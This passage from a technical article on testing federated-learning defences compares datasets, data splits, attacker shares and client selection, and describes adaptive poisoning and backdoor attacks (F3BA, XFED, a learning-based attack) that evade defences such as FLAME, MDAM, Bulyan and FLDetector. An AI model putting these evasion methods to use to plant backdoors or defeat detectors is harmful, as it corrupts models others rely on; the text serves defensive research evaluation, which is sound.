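On FEMNIST, the attack with the split pattern had a success rate of only 0.2% against plain averaging, so a paper that tested the trimmed mean against that attack alone could report an excellent-sounding rate of 0.1%. In every other comparison in the table, the trimmed mean did worse than no defence. It did work against a boosted attack in a single round, cutting the success rate on CIFAR-10 from 99.4% to 0.8%. According to Dao and colleagues, the attackers in the longer attacks poisoned only a small share of their data,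 so their updates differed too little from honest ones for the trimmed mean to remove their effect.

Failure on simple images is strong evidence against a defence, but it isn't conclusive. Against the backdoor on rare inputs, Krum did slightly worse than plain averaging on FEMNIST, where the attack's success rate was 96.5% with Krum and 91.6% with averaging. On CIFAR-10, Krum did better, with 32.5% compared to 46.6%. Against the fixed trigger, the median reduced the success rate from 65.2% to 26.4% on FEMNIST but made almost no difference on CIFAR-10. Before rejecting a defence because of one failure, a researcher should also rule out a programming error or badly chosen settings.

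For attacks, by contrast, success on MNIST is more informative than failure. *Not All Edges are Equally Robust* uses IID data for its main experiments because poisoning is hardest there. By the same reasoning, MNIST is a demanding test for an attack, and one that fails it may still be dangerous on harder data.

### What CIFAR-10 adds and what it lacks

A good result on CIFAR-10 is stronger evidence for a defence than one on MNIST, because honest clients' updates vary more on CIFAR-10 and small changes to the model do more damage. CIFAR-10 also allows a wider range of backdoors, since its colour photographs can contain more kinds of trigger. But it shares some of the limitations of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

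CIFAR-10's classes are equal in size, whereas in many real applications some classes are far more common than others. Khan and colleagues imitated this imbalance by removing 90% of the images from nine of the ten classes, then attacked a model trained with the trimmed mean. Accuracy on the full class fell from 86.2% to 64.3%, a loss of about a quarter. The averages they report imply that accuracy on the other nine fell from about 48% to about 23%, a loss of about half. With balanced data, accuracy on that same full class had fallen much further, from 75.8% to 17.3%. A test on balanced data could therefore mislead an operator about which inputs an attack would damage most.

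CIFAR-10 is also too small to represent a large population of phones. Dividing its 50,000 training images evenly among 1,000 clients, the number in *Not All Edges are Equally Robust*, gives each client 50. With 100,000 clients, half would have none. Researchers can reuse images, but then different clients hold the same data and send more similar updates than real clients would.

CIFAR-10 consists of photographs, while well-known deployments such as Gboard and WeBank's credit-risk model use other kinds of data. A defence that works on photographs may also work in these deployments, but a CIFAR-10 experiment can't establish that, because the networks and the attacks that matter are different.

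### Datasets with real clients and other kinds of data

Some public datasets record who produced each example, so researchers can treat each person as a client. LEAF is a collection of such datasets, including FEMNIST, Sentiment140 and Reddit. FLamby is a similar collection for healthcare. The client counts below come from Dao and colleagues, except StackOverflow's, which comes from Khan and colleagues.

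| Dataset | Content | Real clients | Average examples per client | Main drawback for testing defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | Handwritten letters and digits | 3,550 writers | 227 | Images are as small and plain as MNIST's |
| Sentiment140 | Tweets labelled by sentiment | 660,120 users | 2.4 | Very little data per client |
| Reddit | Comments, for next-word prediction | 83,293 users | 247 | More costly to train on |
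| StackOverflow | Posts, for next-word prediction | 342,477 users | 397 | Most users never take part in a simulation |
| FLamby | Medical data | A few institutions per dataset | varies | Too few clients for many tests |
| Network-intrusion data | Tables of traffic records | none | – | Researchers still have to invent the clients |

FEMNIST is the easiest step up from MNIST. It has real differences in handwriting and more clients, and a small network can still learn it. There is more than one version. Khan and colleagues describe a version with 3,400 clients and 671,585 images, whereas Dao and colleagues list 3,550 clients and 805,263 images. Many researchers also use only part of it, such as the digits or a few hundred writers, so results on "FEMNIST" may not be directly comparable.

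StackOverflow is large enough to represent cross-device training. Khan and colleagues trained on it for 1,500 rounds with 50 clients per round, so at most 75,000 users, or 22% of the total, could take part. This makes the dataset unsuitable for FLDetector and other defences that need a history for each client. With plain averaging, an untargeted attack had no effect when fewer than 2% of users were malicious, even though 2% is almost 7,000 people. Testing a defence against so few attackers would show only whether it harmed normal training, because there would be no damage to prevent.

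Medical datasets such as those in FLamby come closest to cross-silo deployments, but they generally have fewer than five clients, which is why Khan and colleagues left them out of their 2023 paper. One attacker among four clients is 25%, so researchers cannot set the share of attackers at the usual 20%. Krum's theorem requires more than $2f+2$ clients, so it does not apply to four hospitals even if only one is malicious. Researchers could split each hospital into several simulated clients, but clients from the same hospital would resemble each other more than separate hospitals do.

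Tabular data can show whether a defence depends on some property of images. *GShield* (2025) tests its defence on two network-intrusion datasets as well as Fashion-MNIST and handwritten digits, with 50 clients. The clients are still simulated, because it uses a Dirichlet split to make their data heterogeneous. *Not All Edges are Equally Robust* also uses the tabular datasets Purchase100 and Texas100 in its additional experiments.

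Tests on small language models also exist. The suite by Dao and colleagues uses ALBERT, a compact language model, to classify the sentiment of tweets, and an LSTM, an older type of network, to predict the next word in Reddit comments. All its models have fewer than 20 million parameters, to reflect clients' limited resources, whereas many language models that companies now fine-tune have billions. Fine-tuning starts from a model that already works well, so honest updates may be smaller relative to the model, and a clipping limit chosen for a digit classifier would not indicate the right limit. An operator who plans to fine-tune a large language model would need to test the defence on a similar model.

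## Setting up the simulation: data split, training method and number of attackers

After choosing a dataset, researchers must divide it among simulated clients, choose how the clients train, and decide how many of them the attacker controls. These choices can change the measured accuracy by more than ten percentage points even if the defence and the attack stay the same. Data that are too uniform make a defence look stronger than it would be in use, and giving the attacker too many clients makes an attack look more dangerous than it would be.

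### Dividing the data

The simplest option is an IID split, in which the researcher shuffles the dataset and divides it equally among the clients. With CIFAR-10 and 100 clients, each client gets 500 images, about 50 from each class. About half of the 50 defence papers that Khan and colleagues surveyed use IID data. IID data is the easiest case for most defences, because honest clients' updates differ only by chance.

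Minghong Fang and colleagues introduced a group-based split in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019), which is also the source of the attack that Khan and colleagues used on the trimmed mean. With ten classes, the researcher divides the clients into ten groups, one for each class, and chooses a bias $b$. Group $i$ receives a share $b$ of the images in class $i$, and each of the other groups receives $(1-b)/9$ of them. The researcher then deals each group's images at random to its members. (Khan and colleagues print the smaller share as $b/9$, but the shares would then add up to one only at $b=0.5$.)

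At $b=0.1$ this split is IID. At $b=0.5$, a CIFAR-10 client has 250 images from its group's main class and about 28 from each of the others. At $b=0.9$, it has 450 from the main class and five or six from each of the others. All clients have about 500 images, and the ten clients in a group share the same mix of classes.

A Dirichlet split relies on a probability distribution that produces random shares adding up to one. A parameter $\alpha$ controls how equal the shares are. Researchers use it in two ways:

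- **Per client.** *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* (2019) draws a mix of classes for each client. One client's mix might be 60% cats, 30% ships and a little of everything else.
- **Per class.** *Heterogeneity-Guided Client Sampling* (2023) draws, for each class, the share of its images that goes to each client. The clients then differ in how many images they have as well as in their mix of classes.

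The same $\alpha$ produces different levels of unevenness in the two versions. The per-client version divides $\alpha$ among the classes, so with ten classes each has a parameter of $\alpha/10$. In the per-class version with many clients, a client's ten class counts behave almost like independent random numbers, each with the full parameter $\alpha$. The resulting class mixes are about as uneven as those from the per-client version with a parameter of $10\alpha$. A paper that reports only "Dirichlet, $\alpha=0.5$" therefore has not fully specified its data split.

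Measuring the result avoids this ambiguity. *Federated Visual Classification with Real-World Data Distribution* (2020) compares each client's class mix $q_k$ with the overall mix $p$ and averages the distances:

$$\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\lVert q_k - p\rVert_1$$

Here $n_k/n$ is client $k$'s share of all the examples, and the distance is the sum of the absolute differences over the classes. It is 0 if every client has the overall mix of classes. With ten equal classes, it is 1.8 if every client has only one class. For the group-based split, it is $2(b-0.1)$.

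Khan and colleagues tested the trimmed mean with both kinds of split on Fashion-MNIST, using the same untargeted attack. The table adds the average distance for each split, calculated from the definitions above. The Dirichlet values assume the per-class version, which fits the client sizes and class counts that Khan and colleagues plot.

| Split | Average distance | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
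|---|---|---|---|
| Group-based, bias 0.1 (IID) | 0 | 89% | 84% |
| Group-based, bias 0.9 | 1.6 | 84% | 75% |
| Dirichlet, $\alpha=0.5$ | about 0.9 | 88% | 80% |
| Dirichlet, $\alpha=0.1$ | about 1.4 | 86% | 59% |

The attack caused a 27-point drop with the most uneven Dirichlet split but only a 9-point drop with the most uneven group-based split, although the group-based split has the larger average distance. Khan and colleagues attribute the difference to the IID data within each group, which makes the clients' updates form clusters. Under a Dirichlet split, the honest updates scatter and a malicious one can go undetected among them. Differences in client size may also contribute, because a client with few images sends a noisier update. The experiment does not separate the two explanations.

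This difference is not visible in the accuracy without an attack, which was 84% with one split and 86% with the other. A second, stronger attack reduced accuracy to 51% with the most uneven Dirichlet split. Someone who tested only with the group-based split could therefore conclude that the trimmed mean works well with heterogeneous data.

Khan and colleagues consider the Dirichlet split more realistic because clients in real federated datasets have very different numbers of examples and often lack some classes. Their Dirichlet clients showed both patterns, with between two and ten classes each at $\alpha=0.1$. This resemblance supports the general shape of the split, but it doesn't show which $\alpha$ would suit a particular group of hospitals.

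Neither split can reproduce every difference between real clients. Chen and colleagues list differences in the labels, the amount of data, its quality, and the features of the examples. Two hospitals with different scanners, for instance, may have different-looking images of the same disease, and dividing Fashion-MNIST by label can't imitate that. FEMNIST does contain such differences, but researchers may still add an artificial split. Shejwalkar and colleagues wanted more clients than FEMNIST's 3,400 writers, so they divided each writer's images unevenly among ten clients. This produced 34,000 clients, in groups of ten that share the same handwriting.

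### FedSGD or FedAvg

About 40% of the surveyed papers train with FedSGD. It needs many more rounds than FedAvg, and an attack can do more damage during them. In the original study of FedRecover, a method for repairing a poisoned model, FedSGD ran for 2,000 rounds on MNIST and the attack reduced accuracy from 96% to 81%. With FedAvg, Khan and colleagues reached 98% accuracy in 50 rounds, and the same attack reduced it only to 96%.

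The two runs come from different research groups, whose setups may have differed in more than the training method. But Khan and colleagues also ran FedSGD, and the attack reduced accuracy on MNIST from 92% to 80%, so the training method seems to account for much of the gap.

Khan and colleagues explain that FedAvg's faster convergence leaves the attacker less time. An attacker that shifts the model slightly in every round has 50 opportunities instead of 2,000. This explanation is incomplete because honest clients also correct the model in every round. In a simple picture, they close a share $h$ of the distance to the best model each round, and the attacker pushes the model away by a distance $a$. The distance eventually settles at $a/h$. At $a=0.1$, it settles at 10 if $h$ is 1% and at 0.5 if $h$ is 20%. Faster progress by honest clients therefore helps even against an attacker with unlimited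 time.

The picture assumes that $a$ stays the same. Under the trimmed mean, the attacker's push depends on how widely the honest updates spread, and longer local training can widen that spread. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, analysed this trade-off for FedAvg with a robust aggregation rule. If the clients take $K$ local steps, the error that malicious clients can cause, and that more rounds cannot remove, is at most proportional to

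$$\kappa\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{K}+\zeta^2\right)$$

where $\kappa$ measures the weakness of the aggregation rule, as before, $\sigma^2$ is the sampling noise in a single gradient, and $\zeta^2$ limits how much the honest clients' true gradients differ. More local steps average out the noise, so the attacker has less of it to hide in. They do not reduce $\zeta^2$. If $\sigma^2$ is ten times $\zeta^2$, going from one step to ten reduces the expression from $11\zeta^2$ to $2\zeta^2$, but no further increase can bring it below $\zeta^2$.

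The result requires smaller steps as $K$ grows, so that honest clients do not drift apart. Allouah and colleagues followed this rule in experiments on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, and accuracy under the stronger attacks improved as they increased $K$ from 5 to 35.

A defence can still work after many rounds of training if few clients are malicious. Shejwalkar and colleagues ran 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients sending poisoned updates. The attack had no effect on MultiKrum or the trimmed mean, and it reduced accuracy by less than 5% under norm clipping.

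Testing a defence with FedSGD can make it look more useful than it would be with FedAvg. In the MNIST results, a perfect defence could recover 15 points with FedSGD but only two with FedAvg. An operator who plans to use FedAvg needs to know how much a defence adds to FedAvg, which can't be inferred from a large gain over poisoned FedSGD.

### How many clients the attacker controls

Most tests of untargeted poisoning give the attacker a large share of a small population. Khan and colleagues use 20% because it is a common benchmark. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared the usual settings with those they consider practical for cross-device training:

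| Setting | Usual in research on untargeted poisoning | Practical for phones, according to Shejwalkar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Total clients | 50 to 100 | 1,000 to 10 billion |
| Clients per round | all | a small fraction |
| Malicious clients that poison data | 20% to 50% | at most 0.1% |
| Malicious clients that send poisoned updates | 20% to 50% | at most 0.01% |

The practical figures come from surveys and discussions among experts, so they are informed judgements, not measurements of real attacks. Shejwalkar and colleagues support them by estimating the cost of an attack. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and take control of their software to send poisoned updates, but would also have to avoid malware detection and might need engineers to keep up with changes to the app. Someone with that much access to people's phones could make money more directly, for example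 by stealing passwords.

At $25 each, 100,000 phones, or 0.01% of a billion, would cost $2.5 million. But the cost limits the number of malicious clients rather than their share, and the same 100,000 phones would make up about 9% of the clients of an app with a million honest users. A limit of 0.01% may therefore suit Gboard but not a much smaller app. Shejwalkar and colleagues also assume that the operator keeps out fake accounts, and they argue that an operator who can't should fix that problem before using federated learning.

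Such small percentages don't apply to training among a few hospitals or banks, where one malicious client in ten is already 10%. Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated cross-silo training with 50 organisations, some of whose users supplied poisoned data, and found that the poisoning had no effect even with plain averaging. They did not test an organisation that sends poisoned updates itself, because they consider that threat impractical.

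Small shares of malicious clients are also hard to simulate. With 100 clients, the smallest possible share is 1%. Shejwalkar and colleagues report results for a share of 0.01% on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients, which is a tenth of a client and so cannot represent a fixed set of attackers.

Their FEMNIST results are also inconsistent. The losses given earlier, ten points from poisoned updates and two from poisoned data, come from the paper's introduction, but in the results section they are about two and five points. A ten-point loss would weaken the paper's argument that plain averaging is highly robust in practice.

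On StackOverflow, which has a larger population, Khan and colleagues found a large effect on next-word prediction when 20% of clients were malicious. They report both 2%, as mentioned earlier, and 5% as the threshold below which the attack had no effect on plain averaging. They tested 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%, so the discrepancy affects only the result at 2%. Under either threshold, the attack had no effect at 1%, which is about 3,400 users.

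This doesn't show that plain averaging is safe against 3,400 attackers, because the attack was designed to stay within the limits of the trimmed mean. An attacker facing plain averaging could boost its updates instead. With 1% of clients malicious and 50 selected per round, about 39% of rounds would include at least one attacker.

### Which clients take part in each round

Many attack papers assume that a fixed number of malicious clients takes part in every round. In cross-device training, however, the server selects clients at random, and the attacker has to wait for its clients' turn. If $m$ of $N$ clients are malicious and the server selects $s$, the probability of selecting exactly $k$ malicious ones is

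$$P(k)=\frac{\binom{m}{k}\binom{N-m}{s-k}}{\binom{N}{s}}$$

If 10 of 100 clients are malicious and the server selects 10 clients at random each round, the chance of selecting at least one malicious client is 67%. The chance of selecting at least four is only 0.8%, or about one round in 120. An experiment that puts four malicious clients in every round therefore gives the attacker far more influence than random selection would.

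Chen and colleagues make the same point by calculating that an attacker must control 71 of the 100 clients to have a 99% chance of getting at least four into a round. The formula above gives 69, which barely affects their argument. Their figure is correct if the server makes ten independent draws and can select the same client twice, which real servers do not do.

Their second example is less convincing. They put the chance of an attack lasting five rounds at $0.1^5$, or 0.001%, and call it almost impossible, but that is the chance that one particular client takes part in five given rounds. If the attacker controls ten clients and needs only one of them to take part in each round, the chance is $0.67^5$, or about 13%.

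Random selection also explains part of the robustness that Shejwalkar and colleagues found. In their FEMNIST experiment, about three of the 34,000 clients (0.01%) were malicious, and the server selected 50 clients in each of 500 rounds. On average, the first malicious client would take part after about 230 rounds, and there is an 11% chance that none would take part. They measure an attack by the highest accuracy the model reaches in any round, so a model that learned well before the first attack scores well even if a poisoned update later ruins it. This is fair if the server checks every model and keeps the best one, but not if it deploys the latest.

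Random selection occasionally produces a malicious majority, as described earlier, but a smaller excess of attackers can also harm a defence. For example, a trimmed mean may drop two values from each end. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious and the server selects ten, three or more of those selected would be malicious in 32% of rounds, and at least half would be malicious in 2.5%.

Allouah and colleagues worked out how many clients per round are enough to keep the attackers below half. If a share $\beta$ of all clients is malicious and training lasts $T$ rounds, a robust rule can cope with every round with probability at least $p$ if the server selects

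$$\left\lceil\frac{2\ln\!\big(4T/(1-p)\big)}{\ln\!\big(1/(4\beta(1-\beta))\big)}\right\rceil+2$$

clients or more. For 500 rounds and a probability of 99%, this gives:

| Share of clients that are malicious | Clients per round that are enough |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10 |
| 10% | 26 |
| 20% | 57 |
| 30% | 143 |

These numbers do not depend on the total number of clients, unless there are too few to select from. A server that selects at least 57 phones per round could meet the condition for 20%, but a simulation that selects 10 of 100 clients could not. A poor result in that simulation might come from the small sample rather than the defence.

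The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In an experiment on FEMNIST with 30 malicious clients out of 150, training failed when the server selected fewer than 30 clients per round, which is about half the number in the table. Meeting the condition can also mean discarding most of the values that clients send. For 15 malicious clients out of 150, Allouah and colleagues selected 26 clients per round and set the rule to withstand 11 attackers, although a round would include fewer than three on average. A trimmed mean with that setting drops 22 of the 26 values for each parameter.

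### Ideal and practical conditions

Chen and colleagues tested how much realistic conditions change the results of backdoor attacks. They used six datasets of images, text and tables. Each simulation had 100 clients, of which between 1% and 10% were malicious, and 10 clients took part in each round. In the ideal setting, the clients had IID data, equal computing power and reliable connections. In the practical setting, a Dirichlet split made the data uneven, slower devices did less training, and some updates failed to arrive. FEMNIST was split by writer in both settings.

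In the ideal setting, several attacks succeeded almost completely on many datasets. In the practical setting, results depended much more on the attack and the dataset. On Texas100, a set of hospital records, a backdoor on rare inputs remained effective, while three other attacks were much weaker. On Purchase100, a set of shopping records, one attack succeeded at only one proportion of malicious clients, and it ruined the model's ordinary accuracy, which an operator would probably notice. Several attacks still worked well on CIFAR-10 and the two text datasets.

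Chen and colleagues conclude that idealised tests substantially overestimate the risk of poisoning. They attribute the difference partly to random selection and the small number of attackers. But by their own definition, the two settings differ only in the data, the devices and the connections, so comparing them can't show how much random selection or the number of attackers matters. The comparison also can't show which of the three differences weakened the attacks, because all three changed at once.

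The comparison covers only backdoors, and Chen and colleagues applied no defence. Uneven data made some backdoors less reliable under plain averaging, but in tests by Khan and colleagues it made the trimmed mean much weaker against untargeted poisoning. These findings are compatible because uneven data can disrupt an attack and also make malicious updates harder to recognise. An operator therefore can't assume that realistic data will favour either the attacker or the defender.

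Chen and colleagues justify leaving out defences by pointing to the software that operators can use. All 14 platforms in their survey list FedAvg, and the three with a security guarantee also list a robust aggregation rule. IBM FL offers Krum, while Alibaba's FederatedScope and the open-source Flower offer Krum and Bulyan, a more elaborate method that builds on Krum. Eight of the 14 platforms are suitable for real deployments as well as simulations, and of these only IBM FL and FederatedScope list a robust rule.

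A list of features does not show which ones operators turn on. Platforms also change between releases, so anyone choosing one should check its current documentation. Half of the platforms, including IBM FL and Flower, also list secure aggregation, which in its basic form cannot be used with Krum.

### Choosing settings for a particular system

An unrealistically strong attacker does not compensate for unrealistically easy data. In the IID test on Fashion-MNIST, the trimmed mean kept 84% accuracy with 20% of clients malicious. A phone app would probably have more varied data, which could lower the accuracy, and a smaller share of attackers, which could raise it. The test does not show which effect would be larger.

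Researchers can separate the two effects by changing one setting at a time. For a phone app, they could start with FedAvg, a measured level of heterogeneity, random selection and at least 10,000 simulated clients, so that 0.01% is at least one client. They could then raise the share of malicious clients in steps, from 0.01% to 20%, until the defence fails. An operator can compare the point of failure with the number of phones an attacker could afford. A test at 20% alone does not allow this comparison, but a defence that passes it on realistic data has a useful safety margin.

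For a group of ten hospitals, the natural test has ten clients, one or two of them malicious, and all ten take part in every round. Random selection then gives no protection, and the differences between hospitals matter more than the size of the population. If the hospitals' data are unavailable, researchers can repeat the test with several Dirichlet splits and report the average distance for each. The hospitals could later use their counts of each diagnosis to calculate their own distance and find the test with the closest value.

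## Choosing attacks that could prove the defence wrong

After setting up the simulation, researchers choose which attacks to run in it, and this choice limits what the results can mean. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be all the attacks that the threat model allows, and $\mathcal{T}$ the few that the researchers ran. If $\mathrm{Acc}(a)$ is the defended model's accuracy under attack $a$, then

$$\min_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\mathrm{Acc}(a)\;\le\;\min_{a\in\mathcal{T}}\mathrm{Acc}(a)$$

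An operator needs to know the model's accuracy under the worst possible attack, but an experiment measures accuracy only under the attacks it tests. The measured accuracy is therefore an upper bound on accuracy under the worst attack. For backdoors, the measured attack success rate is a lower bound on the success rate of the best possible attack.

Such a bound can be loose. When Khan and colleagues tested the trimmed mean on the most uneven Fashion-MNIST split, accuracy was 59% under one optimised attack and 51% under another. If they had stopped after the first attack, they would have overstated the worst-case accuracy by at least eight points. A better attack might reduce accuracy further.

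### From random noise to adaptive attacks

In the weakest attacks, malicious clients ignore the defence and send random noise, reverse the signs of their updates or train on wrong labels. In an optimised attack, the attacker searches for the most harmful update that a known aggregation rule will still accept. Both attacks on the trimmed mean were of this type. In the first, by Minghong Fang and colleagues, the attacker always pushes the model in the opposite direction to the honest clients' average update. In the second, which Shejwalkar and Houmansadr published in 2021, the attacker chooses a direction that suits the dataset and searches in every round for the largest shift that the rule will accept.

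An adaptive attack takes every part of the defence into account, including any thresholds, clustering or records of past updates.

| Attack | What the attacker uses | What a defence shows by stopping it |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise or reversed signs | Nothing about the defence | It can handle crude attacks |
| Flipped labels | Its own clients' data | It limits harm from clients that otherwise train normally |
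| Optimised against an aggregation rule | The rule, and honest updates or estimates of them | It limits the harm from updates made to pass that rule |
| Adapted to the whole defence | Every step of the defence | The testers found no way around it |

About 40% of the 50 papers that Khan and colleagues surveyed used simple attacks such as random noise, flipped labels and reversed signs. Earlier work had already shown that these attacks do little damage, even when the attacker is in a strong position. Some of these papers may also have used stronger attacks.

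### Adapting an attack to FLDetector

Khan and colleagues designed an attack on FLDetector in which each malicious client sends roughly the update the server predicts, plus a harmful shift. They based the size of the shift on how far updates normally deviate from the predictions.

The tests of FLDetector covered 32 settings, using four datasets, FedSGD and FedAvg, and between 5% and 20% malicious clients. FLDetector missed more than half of the malicious clients in 25 settings, including 20 in which it missed all of them. It caught every malicious client in only two settings, both on CIFAR-10 with FedSGD.

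In some settings, FLDetector also flagged many honest clients. On MNIST with FedSGD and 20 of 100 clients malicious, it flagged 45% of the honest clients and none of the malicious ones. Removing the flagged clients would leave 44 honest and 20 malicious clients, raising the malicious share from 20% to 31% and helping the attacker.

FLDetector had already missed every malicious client on perturbed FEMNIST under an ordinary optimised attack, so the results from the eight FEMNIST settings are weak evidence of the effect of adaptation. Under the adaptive attack, it missed more than half of the malicious clients in 17 of the other 24 settings. Khan and colleagues also report only detection rates for this attack, not the model's accuracy, and an update close to the server's prediction might escape detection but do little harm.

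The FLDetector paper had already tested its defence against an adaptive attack based on the same idea, and the defence withstood it. Together, the two results show that a defence that withstands one version of an adaptive attack may still fail against another.

### Defences that later attacks broke

In 2023, Pei Fang and Jinghui Chen tested seven backdoor defences in *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning*. They used CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a harder image dataset, and divided the data unevenly among 20 clients, four of them malicious. Their attack, F3BA, flips the signs of the roughly 1% of the model's parameters that matter least for ordinary accuracy, and adjusts the trigger to suit the model.

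Two older attacks failed on Tiny-ImageNet against all three of the robust aggregation methods tested, so a study that used only those attacks would have reported that all three defences worked. The standard version of F3BA defeated two of them. The third, Bulyan, failed only after Fang and Chen changed how the attack selects parameters and made it stay closer to the shared model. The adapted attack then succeeded on 61% of triggered images on CIFAR-10 and 93% on Tiny-ImageNet after 100 rounds. With two malicious clients instead of four, it succeeded on only about 10% on each dataset, so Bulyan still protected against a smaller attack. The noise that CRFL needed to stop F3BA reduced the model's accuracy by nearly half.

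The next year, *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) attacked newer defences that had resisted earlier optimised attacks. The experiments used Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 with IID data, and FEMNIST with its natural differences between writers. Between 2% and 30% of clients were malicious.

Their targets included FLAME and MDAM. In MDAM, clients send running averages of their gradients and the server averages the $n-f$ that lie closest together. The attack moves each malicious update just close enough to the honest ones to pass the check. The table gives the backdoor's success rate on Fashion-MNIST for attackers with different knowledge.

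| Attack | FLAME, 10% malicious | MDAM, 20% malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Older attack, not adapted | 1% | 1% |
| New attack, knowing neither the defence nor honest updates | 77% | 45% |
| New attack, knowing only honest updates | 83% | 61% |
| New attack, knowing only the defence | 90% | 68% |
| New attack, knowing both | 95% | 99% |

The model's ordinary accuracy stayed at about 92% under all the new attacks, so monitoring accuracy alone would not have revealed them. The number of malicious clients still mattered. When they made up 10% of clients, MDAM held every version of the attack to a 1% success rate on Fashion-MNIST, but the best version reached 67% on CIFAR-10. With the same share of malicious clients, an attack that used no knowledge of the defence or of honest updates succeeded against FLDetector on 99% of triggered Fashion-MNIST images. This result fills part of the gap left by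 Khan and colleagues because it shows harm to the model as well as missed detections.

Adaptation may not explain the whole difference between the first row and the others. The older attack, DBA, gives each malicious client one piece of the trigger, while the new attack gives every malicious client the whole trigger. *SoK: Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026) compared whole and split triggers using the same four malicious clients out of 100. Under FLAME, the whole trigger succeeded on 28% of CIFAR-10 images and the split trigger on 9%, but both stayed below 2% on Fashion-MNIST. The settings differ from Yang and colleagues', but this suggests that the whole trigger alone would not have broken FLAME on Fashion-MNIST.

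Most optimised attacks also assume that malicious clients share information. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) removes this assumption. Each malicious client works alone and knows only its own data and the shared models it has received. It uses the typical change in the shared model between rounds to estimate how much its update can deviate without looking unusual. Mouri and colleagues tested the attack with 20% of clients malicious on six datasets, five of them with IID data. They report that it broke eight of nine defences, all except FLTrust.

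The damage varied widely. This table shows how many percentage points of accuracy four of the defences lost on Fashion-MNIST. MPAF and PoisonedFL are attacks that use fake clients, and the two XFED columns differ only in the direction of the harmful shift.

| Defence | *A Little Is Enough* | MPAF | PoisonedFL | XFED, sign direction | XFED, unit-vector direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 8.9 | 1.5 | 25.4 | 7.3 | 19.0 |
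| MultiKrum | 10.3 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 9.9 |
| FLAME | 3.9 | 2.6 | 4.1 | 5.2 | 67.5 |
| FLTrust | 6.3 | 8.3 | 2.7 | 0.6 | 1.8 |

Each defence in the table has a different worst attack, so testing with only one attack is not enough. FLAME looks safe in four of the five columns but fails badly in the fifth. A researcher who tried XFED with only the sign direction would have measured a loss of five points instead of 68.

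"Broke" is also too strong a word for some of the eight defences. FoolsGold, which gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble each other, lost less than five points on Fashion-MNIST but 54 on CIFAR-10. FLTrust's good results call for caution because none of the attacks in the table was designed for it.

*When Clients Are Orchestrated* (Shaaban, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) describes a more closely coordinated attack, in which a central attacker directs the malicious clients and changes their behaviour as training proceeds. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the attack could reduce accuracy from over 90% to below 10% despite several defences.

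### The same lesson from adversarial examples

Researchers who study adversarial examples faced this problem earlier. An adversarial example is an input with a small change, often too small for a person to notice, that makes a trained model give a wrong answer. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues describe common mistakes in testing defences against such inputs. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their own list overlaps with this earlier work, including in the advice to use adaptive attacks.

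That advice proved necessary but not sufficient. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 published defences whose creators had already tried to test them adaptively. People usually design a defence to stop the attacks they can think of, so their own adaptive tests may miss the same weaknesses as the design. Someone else with a reason to break the defence may try different attacks.

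A thorough search for attacks takes more computation in federated learning. A researcher can try thousands of altered images on one trained model, but each new poisoning attack needs its own training run. Researchers may therefore stop sooner, and a defence that passes has often been tested against only a few variants.

Surveys of backdoor research suggest that adaptive tests are common but not yet standard. *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025, most of them not about federated learning. About 58% considered an adaptive attacker, with a higher share at security conferences (67%) than at AI conferences (55%). The 58% figure contradicts the survey's introduction, which says that researchers "almost never" test against adaptive attackers. The other attacks in these papers were often old, and the survey dates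 the newest of the five most popular to 2021.

Abad and colleagues also ran their own experiments and found that testing a defence against difficult attacks cannot replace testing it against simple ones. BadNets, a 2017 attack that usually marks images with a small visible patch, succeeded on 93.8% of triggered images against a defence that clusters the training data. They recommend using varied attacks rather than many similar ones, because five attacks that all hide in the same way may test only one part of a defence.

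### Would a real attacker know this much?

A defender can reply that no real attacker sees every honest update and knows every server setting. Parts of this reply are stronger than others.

Keeping the aggregation rule secret gives little protection. Employees and software suppliers may know it, and some attacks don't require knowing it. An attacker who knew neither the defence nor the honest updates succeeded 77% of the time against FLAME on Fashion-MNIST.

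Hiding the honest updates can help more, particularly when clients' data differ. Malicious clients can estimate honest updates by training normally on their own data, but this works less well if their data are unusual. On FEMNIST, with 10% of clients malicious, the attack designed for MDAM succeeded on 83% of triggered images when the attacker saw the honest updates. Without them it succeeded on 44%, hardly better than the older attack's 43%. Similarly, Shejwalkar's Divide-and-Conquer defence failed on FEMNIST only when attackers knew the honest gradients. In such cases, the reply is reasonable if the operator can explain why the attacker could not get or estimate the honest updates.

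The strongest version of the reply concerns the number of attackers. Mouri and colleagues reject the view that plain averaging is enough for real systems, and XFED does weaken the argument that coordinating many infected phones is too difficult. But it does not reduce the number of phones the attacker must infect. In their test with 50,000 simulated clients, 10,000 (20%) were malicious, far above the 0.01% that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider practical.

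If a fully informed attacker fails, less informed attackers using the same method should fail too. If the attack succeeds, researchers can withhold one piece of information from the attacker at a time, as Yang and colleagues did, to find out which secret the defence depends on.

### Designing an adaptive test

1. **State the claim.** Specify how many clients the attacker controls, what it knows, and how much damage would count as failure. A defence that claims to work only while its rule is secret needs a test with an attacker who does not know the rule, but the published claim should then include that condition.

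2. **List what an update must do to pass.** Go through the defence step by step. To pass FLAME, an update must be no longer than the median and point in roughly the same direction as the majority. If a step uses past rounds, the condition must cover several rounds together.

3. **Run the attack without the defence.** It should do clear damage under plain averaging. If it does not, the attack needs more work before it can test anything.

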